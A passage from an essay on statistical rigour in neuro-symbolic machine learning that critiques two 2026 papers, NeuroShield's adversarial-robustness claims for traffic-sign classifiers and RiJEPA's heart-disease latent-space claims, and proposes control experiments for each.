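A test that treats photographs rather than training runs as its samples can show that one trained network beats another, but it can't show that the training method is better. Fixing the number of runs in advance also matters, because a researcher who keeps adding seeds until the p-value falls below 0.05 will find false gains far more than 5% of the time. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in game-playing agents, uses a preregistered plan and the same 30 seeds for every architecture.

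When several measures could each support the claim, the threshold has to be stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of tests, so ten tests would each need a p-value below 0.005. Detecting the 0.3-point gain would then take about 166 runs per arm instead of 98. Holm's method also controls the risk of any false positive but loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The number of tests includes every combination of measure, dataset and comparison that could count as a success.

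No correction for multiple tests is needed if the claim requires every test to succeed. For example, a researcher might accept that rules improve interpretability only if concept accuracy and the effect of editing both rise. One lucky result is then not enough to support the claim, but the researcher is more likely to miss a real improvement.

### Reading the results

Only a narrow confidence interval can show that a measure stayed the same. With 98 runs per arm and a spread of 0.75 points, the 95% interval extends about 0.2 points on either side of the measured difference. With five runs per arm, it extends more than one point. In the table below, "flat" means the whole interval lies within a margin the researcher chose in advance as too small to matter. Changes are relative to the λ = 0 network unless otherwise noted.

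| Pattern of results | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Rule satisfaction rises, concept accuracy stays flat | The network's answers contradict each other less, but its concepts are no better. This doesn't support a claim of interpretability. |
| Rule satisfaction rises, and the network recognises fewer real stop signs | The network satisfies the rule partly by avoiding the label (vacuous satisfaction). |
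| Task accuracy and rule satisfaction are high, but concepts differ between seeds | The rules and labels don't fix what the concepts mean. |
| Concept accuracy rises, but probes and edits to the representation show no change | The improvement is in the heads, not in the latent space. |
| Accuracy rises only when the rule is also applied at prediction time | The prediction step causes the gain. This is close to what happened with the "A but B" rule. |
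| True and placebo rules produce the same gain | The extra loss acts as a general regulariser, and the content of the rules doesn't matter. |
| Attribute labels without a rule loss produce the same gain | The labels are responsible, and the rule loss is unnecessary. |
| Accuracy rises equally on ordinary and shifted photographs | The network is better at the task but no less sensitive to the shift. |
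| Accuracy rises under one attack but stays flat under the strongest | The weaker attack has probably failed, so there is no evidence of greater robustness. |
| The interval includes both zero and a gain that would matter | The experiment is inconclusive and needs more runs. |
| Concept accuracy, selectivity and the effect of edits all rise, and true rules beat placebo rules on each | The content of the rules made the latent space easier to interpret by these measures. Whether people benefit still needs a study with people. |
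| Accuracy under the strongest attack rises, and true rules beat both placebo rules and attribute labels alone | The content of the rules made the network more robust to that kind of attack, but not necessarily to others. |

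## Two claims from 2026 put to the test

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report that adding rules to adversarial training raised NeuroShield's accuracy on attacked photographs by 17 to 18 percentage points. Huang and Raza report that rules reorganised the latent space of a model for heart disease. Each paper, from early 2026, gives enough detail to work out how much of its result the rules could have caused.

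### What NeuroShield adds to training

NeuroShield trains on photographs and attacked copies of them. It makes the copies with one of two attacks, both limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time, so it usually finds more harmful changes.

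The rules come from a table of each sign type's shape, colours, icon and category. This table affects the loss in two places.

One term is a form of label smoothing. For each photograph, it rewards the network for spreading its confidence evenly over all the sign types that share the true type's attributes. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues call this a semantic loss, but unlike the loss of Xu and colleagues, it requires the correct label. If the term has a weight of 1 and the photograph shows one of the benchmark's eight speed limits, the term and the task loss together train the network towards a target of 0.5625 for the correct limit and 0.0625 for each of the other seven.

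The other term, the joint rule loss, compares the network's confidence in a sign type with its confidence in all of that type's attributes together. Apart from a small constant, it simplifies to:

**joint rule loss = log p(sign type) − Σ wⱼ log p(attribute j), or zero if that is negative**

When the network classifies the sign type correctly, the attributes in this formula are the sign's true attributes, and −log p(attribute j) is the ordinary cross-entropy for an attribute label. Much of the rule loss therefore amounts to supervised training on attribute labels. The weights wⱼ rise for the attributes the network gets wrong most often.

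The remaining part, log p(sign type), lowers the network's confidence in its answer, which works against the task loss. With a rule weight of 0.5, it cancels half of the task loss's push towards the correct sign type whenever the penalty is active. The penalty is active most of the time. For example, if the network gives the sign type and each of four attributes a probability of 0.9, and the weights are 1, the attribute probabilities multiply to 0.66. That is less than 0.9, so the penalty is still active, at 0.32.

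NeuroShield also raises the rule weight for difficult batches. The full system therefore combines attribute labels, softened labels, a push towards lower confidence and extra emphasis on difficult photographs. Its extra heads are less likely to explain any gain, because each has only about 66,000 weights.

### A baseline that fails on ordinary photographs

These are the accuracies for all eight versions of the network. The descriptions assume that the arms labelled "FGSM-Clean" and "PGD-Clean" trained on both attacked and ordinary photographs, as NeuroShield does:

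| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary photographs, with rules | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM copies only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM copies and ordinary photographs | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| The same, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| PGD copies only | **4.5%** | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD copies and ordinary photographs | **7.0%** | 44.3% | 39.7% |
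| The same, with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

The headline gain of 17.35 points is the difference between 56.0% and 38.65% in the last column. But the baseline that scored 38.65% under attack recognised only 4.5% of the unaltered photographs, while random guessing among the 43 types would get 2.3% right.

Accuracy under the worst attack can't exceed accuracy without one, so this network's true robustness is at most 4.5%. The 38.65% measures how well the network recognises PGD images, the only kind it trained on, not robustness. The same applies to the network that scored 7.0%.

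Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that the strong attacks distorted the second network's representation of clean photographs. That doesn't explain why the version with rules, trained with the same kind of attack, scored 98.5%. The rules may have stabilised training. But PGD training normally works on this benchmark without rules, so a fault in the baseline seems more likely, such as code that scales clean and attacked photographs differently.

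Two earlier papers show this. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, and Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, studied how to keep a network's explanations stable when its input changes slightly. Both included standard PGD training for comparison:

| Source | Training | No attack | PGD attack |
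| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.6% | 21.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | PGD | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Singh and colleagues | Ordinary | 99.4% | 19.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | PGD | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.5% |
| Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues | PGD with rules | 98.5% | 56.0% |

PGD training without rules reached 83% and 87% accuracy under attack, well above NeuroShield's 56%. Both PGD results come from papers promoting other methods, so there was no incentive to make PGD training look good. The three ordinary networks are about equally vulnerable, which suggests that the attack on NeuroShield wasn't much stronger.

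The comparison isn't exact, because Singh and colleagues used a larger network and augmented data, while NeuroShield was trained for only ten epochs and its paper doesn't state how many steps its PGD attack took. Longer training might raise NeuroShield's score too. Still, these results contradict the paper's statement that standard adversarial training brings only modest improvements of about 10 points, since it brought an improvement of 62 points in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

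### What the FGSM results support

The FGSM arms are a fairer test because their baselines work on ordinary photographs. When the training data included both ordinary photographs and FGSM copies, adding the rules raised accuracy from 46.7% to 63.1% under FGSM and from 34.1% to 42.7% under PGD.

The second gain, 8.6 points, is the best evidence in the paper that NeuroShield's additions help. It is only about half of the 16.4-point gain under FGSM, so the single-step attack overstates the benefit. The abstract's claim that the robustness gain is roughly three times larger also fits the FGSM attack best. Relative to ordinary training, the FGSM-trained network gained 8.3 points under FGSM without rules and 26.4 with them, a ratio of about 3.2. Under PGD, the same two networks gained 9.5 and 17.2 points, a ratio of 1.8.

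The networks trained without attacks show a similar pattern. Adding rules raised accuracy under FGSM by 1.6 points but lowered it under PGD by 5.6. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report this unfavourable result and conclude that symbolic logic alone isn't enough.

In both comparisons, the rules helped more against the weak attack than against the strong one, which may be a sign of gradient masking. An extra experiment makes this more plausible, because a version of NeuroShield trained on much larger FGSM changes (up to half the brightness range) scored 74% under FGSM and 25% under PGD. The softened labels and the push towards lower confidence could both contribute to the masking, because they change the gradients that these attacks follow.

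A stronger set of attacks would show how much of the 8.6 points is real. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives an idea of how much scores usually drop. On its three image benchmarks, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks scored between 4 and 5 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. The reported spread in their scores under attack was about 0.3 points or less. If NeuroShield's training is equally stable, luck with the seed can't explain an 8.6-point gain. But it would be risky to assume so, because Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues don't report results for several seeds, and two of their eight arms failed on ordinary photographs.

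The paper also compares NeuroShield with image transformers, the best of which scored 59.4% under PGD. The transformer results come from an earlier study that used changes as large as the entire brightness range, so they don't show how the transformers would do under the attack used on NeuroShield.

### The evidence on interpretability

NeuroShield's evidence about the latent space is a t-SNE plot in which attacked photographs lie closer to their originals for NeuroShield than for a baseline ResNet. The plot has the usual problems of cluster plots, and it concerns stability, not whether "octagonal" can be found in the representation. The baseline also appears to be an ordinary network without adversarial training. If so, adversarial training alone could explain the difference, since its purpose is to make a network respond to an attacked photograph as it does to the original.

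Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the attribute heads, although they must have measured it, because they used it to set the weights wⱼ. Publishing it for ordinary and attacked photographs would be a useful start, because it would show whether the attributes stay correct when an attack changes the sign type.

### The runs that would decide the NeuroShield claim

The smallest useful experiment has four arms. All of them should use the same modified ResNet-18, the same mixture of ordinary and PGD photographs and the same training schedule:

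| Arm | Attribute information | Softened labels | Joint rule loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. PGD training alone | None | No | No |
| B. Labels without the rule loss | Correct table, learned with cross-entropy | Yes | No |
| C. Full NeuroShield | Correct table | Yes | Yes |
| D. Placebo rules | Scrambled table | Yes | Yes |

The PGD comparisons are of little use until Arm A recognises ordinary photographs about as well as the published baselines do. The paper links to a code repository and offers trained models and logs on request, so finding the fault may not require new training.

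The difference between C and B is the contribution of the joint rule loss. Setting the rule weight to zero wouldn't be a fair substitute for B, because NeuroShield's loss has no separate term for attribute labels, so the heads would learn nothing. If B matches C but beats A, the improvement comes from the attribute labels or the softened labels, and two more arms could separate their effects.

The difference between C and D shows whether the content of the rules matters. To build D, an experimenter could give each sign type another type's complete row of attributes. This keeps every combination of attributes and the size of every group of similar signs. Because the heads learn only from the table, no correct attribute labels contradict the scrambled ones. The rows have to be exchanged between groups, since giving a 30 km/h sign the attributes of a 50 km/h sign might change nothing.

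If the spread between runs is one percentage point, about six runs per arm would detect a difference of two points. That makes 24 runs of ten epochs each. A photograph should count as correctly classified only if the network recognises it both without an attack and under every attack in AutoAttack. This prevents a network from scoring higher under attack than on unaltered photographs.

Without training another model, Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues could divide the errors made under attack into those within a group, such as confusing 30 km/h with 50 km/h signs, and those between groups, such as confusing speed limit signs with stop signs. The attribute rules can't detect errors within a group, so if NeuroShield prevents these just as often as errors between groups, something other than the rules is probably helping.

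Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues posted the paper on 19 January 2026. A brief search found no later version, reply or replication that includes these arms.

### How the heart model learns

Huang and Raza's method, RiJEPA, is a rule-informed joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA hides part of its input and learns to predict the representation of the full input rather than the missing values. The comparison model, Classic JEPA, trains only on patient records.

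The data are the records of 303 patients in Cleveland, which include age, chest pain type, cholesterol and maximum heart rate. Huang and Raza converted the training records into categories and used a program to search for frequent combinations. They kept every rule that ended in "high risk" or "low risk", applied to at least 4% of the records and was right at least 70% of the time. One such rule is that asymptomatic chest pain together with a downsloping ST segment (part of the heart's electrical trace) implies high risk.

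This produced 4,801 rules, or about 16 for every patient in the dataset. A rule needed support from only about a dozen patients. Because every rule ends in a diagnosis, the mined rules only summarise which training patients had heart disease.

RiJEPA minimises the following sum:

**total loss = prediction loss + 2.0 × rule loss + 5.0 × anchor loss**

The rule loss is the energy loss described earlier, with separate encoders for a rule's condition and its conclusion. The anchor loss pulls each patient's predicted point towards the "high risk" or "low risk" point that matches the diagnosis.

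In the appendix, Huang and Raza argue that the comparison is fair because the two models process patient data with identical networks and are given the same records with the same values hidden. These good controls rule out a larger data network as the cause of any improvement. Huang and Raza then conclude that any gain "can be strictly and exclusively attributed to the neuro-symbolic rule constraints". This doesn't follow, because the models also differ in the anchor loss, which has two and a half times the weight of the rule loss.

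The paper counts the anchor loss as one of the rule constraints. This is partly justified, because the encoder for rule conclusions supplies the "high risk" and "low risk" points. But the diagnosis, not a rule, determines which point each patient moves towards.

In the formulas, the rule loss compares only conditions with conclusions and includes no patients. It can affect patients indirectly, because rules and patients pass through the same prediction module. The anchor loss is the only term that pulls patients towards the two risk points, so it is the most likely cause of the clusters around them.

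### Perfect scores on a difficult dataset

Huang and Raza report these results for the test patients:

| Measure | Classic JEPA | RiJEPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe for the diagnosis | 100% | 100% |
| Diagnosis from the nearest risk point | Not applicable | 100% |
| Length of the output vector when the rule input is empty | Not applicable | 5.87 |

Only the linear probe compares the two models, and it shows no difference. The second measure is whether the model places each patient near the correct risk point, which the anchor loss trains it to do. The paper nevertheless describes this measure as zero-shot, meaning that the model performs a task without training for it. The third measure shows that the network produces a finite vector when it receives no rule, which is little evidence that the latent space is stable or interpretable.

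The 100% scores need an explanation. Ordinary classifiers usually diagnose around 85% of the patients in this dataset correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would diagnose 61 test patients (a fifth of the dataset) without a mistake about once in 20,000 attempts. Classic JEPA scored 100% even though it learned its representation without any diagnoses.

The diagnosis may have been among the encoder's inputs. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the dataset, defines the variable "num" as the diagnosis of heart disease. Huang and Raza list this variable as "target_risk" in their table of 14 "clinical and non-invasive test variables". They don't say whether they removed it before training, and they give the encoder's input size only as variable. If the diagnosis was an input, a probe could recover it, and both models would score 100%. An overlap between training and test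 patients could have a similar effect, and the paper doesn't establish whether either problem occurred.

Other results in the paper may also have simpler explanations. RiJEPA predicted the patient data slightly less accurately than Classic JEPA. Huang and Raza attribute this to the model avoiding misleading shortcuts in order to follow clinical logic. But RiJEPA has two extra losses with a combined weight of 7, compared with 1 for the prediction loss, and these could easily reduce prediction accuracy whatever they measured.

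Huang and Raza also used the model to generate new rules by moving step by step towards points where a condition and a conclusion fit well. One generated profile contained markers for both young and senior age. They call this creative interpolation, but no patient can be both. None of the 4,801 rules forbids the combination, because every rule's conclusion is a risk level. A latent space can therefore follow the training rules and still contain impossible profiles.

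### A simulation that tests location

Huang and Raza also trained both models on artificial data, where the correct rule was to add 1 to each of three coordinates. For example, (2, 2, 0) should lead to (3, 3, 1). The valid examples started in two clusters, centred on (2, 2, 0) and (−2, −2, 0). RiJEPA was also trained on corrupted examples, which started in two other clusters, around (−3, 3, 0) and (3, −3, 0), and led to random points.

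The test measured energy, which should be low when a pair obeys the rule. Huang and Raza drew new starting points from both sets of clusters and applied the correct rule to all of them:

| Starting points | Classic JEPA | RiJEPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters of valid examples | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Clusters of corrupted examples | 0.150 | 12.713 |

The paper wrongly calls the pairs in the second row invalid and out-of-distribution, and it treats RiJEPA's high energy on them as a success. Their starting points come from the same clusters as the corrupted training examples, so RiJEPA was trained on that region. The pairs also follow the correct rule, so a model that had learned to add 1 should give them low energy, as Classic JEPA does.

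RiJEPA seems to have learned which region the corrupted examples came from rather than what was wrong with them. That might help reject inputs from a known bad region, but it isn't evidence that the model recognises valid logic.

A better test would reuse the trained models and compare pairs that obey the rule with pairs that break it in each of three places: the valid clusters, the corrupted clusters and a region absent from both models' training data. If the energy depends on the rule, it will be low for every pair that obeys the rule and high for every pair that breaks it. If it depends on location, both kinds of pair will have similar energies in the same place.

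### The runs that would decide the RiJEPA claim

The heart experiment needs three new arms in addition to the two in the paper. Before running the new ones, an experimenter should remove the diagnosis from the encoder's inputs, check that no patient is in both the training and test sets, and repeat the two original arms.

| Arm | Rule loss | Anchor loss | In the paper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
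| Classic JEPA | No | No | Yes |
| Rules only | Yes | No | No |
| Anchor only | No | Yes | No |
| Placebo rules and anchor | Scrambled | Yes | No |
| Full RiJEPA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the anchor-only arm, two fixed points can stand for high and low risk. If this arm produces the same clusters and accuracy as full RiJEPA, the diagnosis labels explain the result. The formulas suggest that the results will match, and that the rules-only arm will do little better than guessing when it assigns patients to the nearest risk point. If it does much better, that would be strong evidence for Huang and Raza's interpretation.

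For the placebo, the experimenter could shuffle "high risk" and "low risk" among the 4,801 conditions, keeping the number of rules for each risk level the same. The placebo matters only if full RiJEPA beats the anchor-only arm.

A single test set of about 61 patients is too small to distinguish between similar arms, because an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of 4.6 points. Cross-validation, in which every patient takes a turn in the test set, would reduce this to about 2 points. The experimenter would have to search for the rules again in each training set, so that no test patient influences them.

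The test should also measure outcomes other than the diagnosis, because both extra losses already represent the diagnosis. Huang and Raza translated one test patient's representation into a readable profile that included a high maximum heart rate, a normal electrocardiogram and no exercise-induced chest pain. Doing this for every patient in each arm that has a rule encoder, and counting how often each item matches the patient's record, would show whether the rules organise the latent space beyond separating the two risk groups.

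All of this would take little computing power, because the encoders have just 64 hidden units and the heart model trained for 100 epochs. The paper doesn't link to code, but its appendix lists most of the settings. In April 2026, Huang repeated the claim that the rules shape the latent space for interpretable learning, in *Statistical Physics Seminar at U Maryland by Yongchao Huang (Aberdeen)*. The talk's abstract doesn't mention any new control runs.
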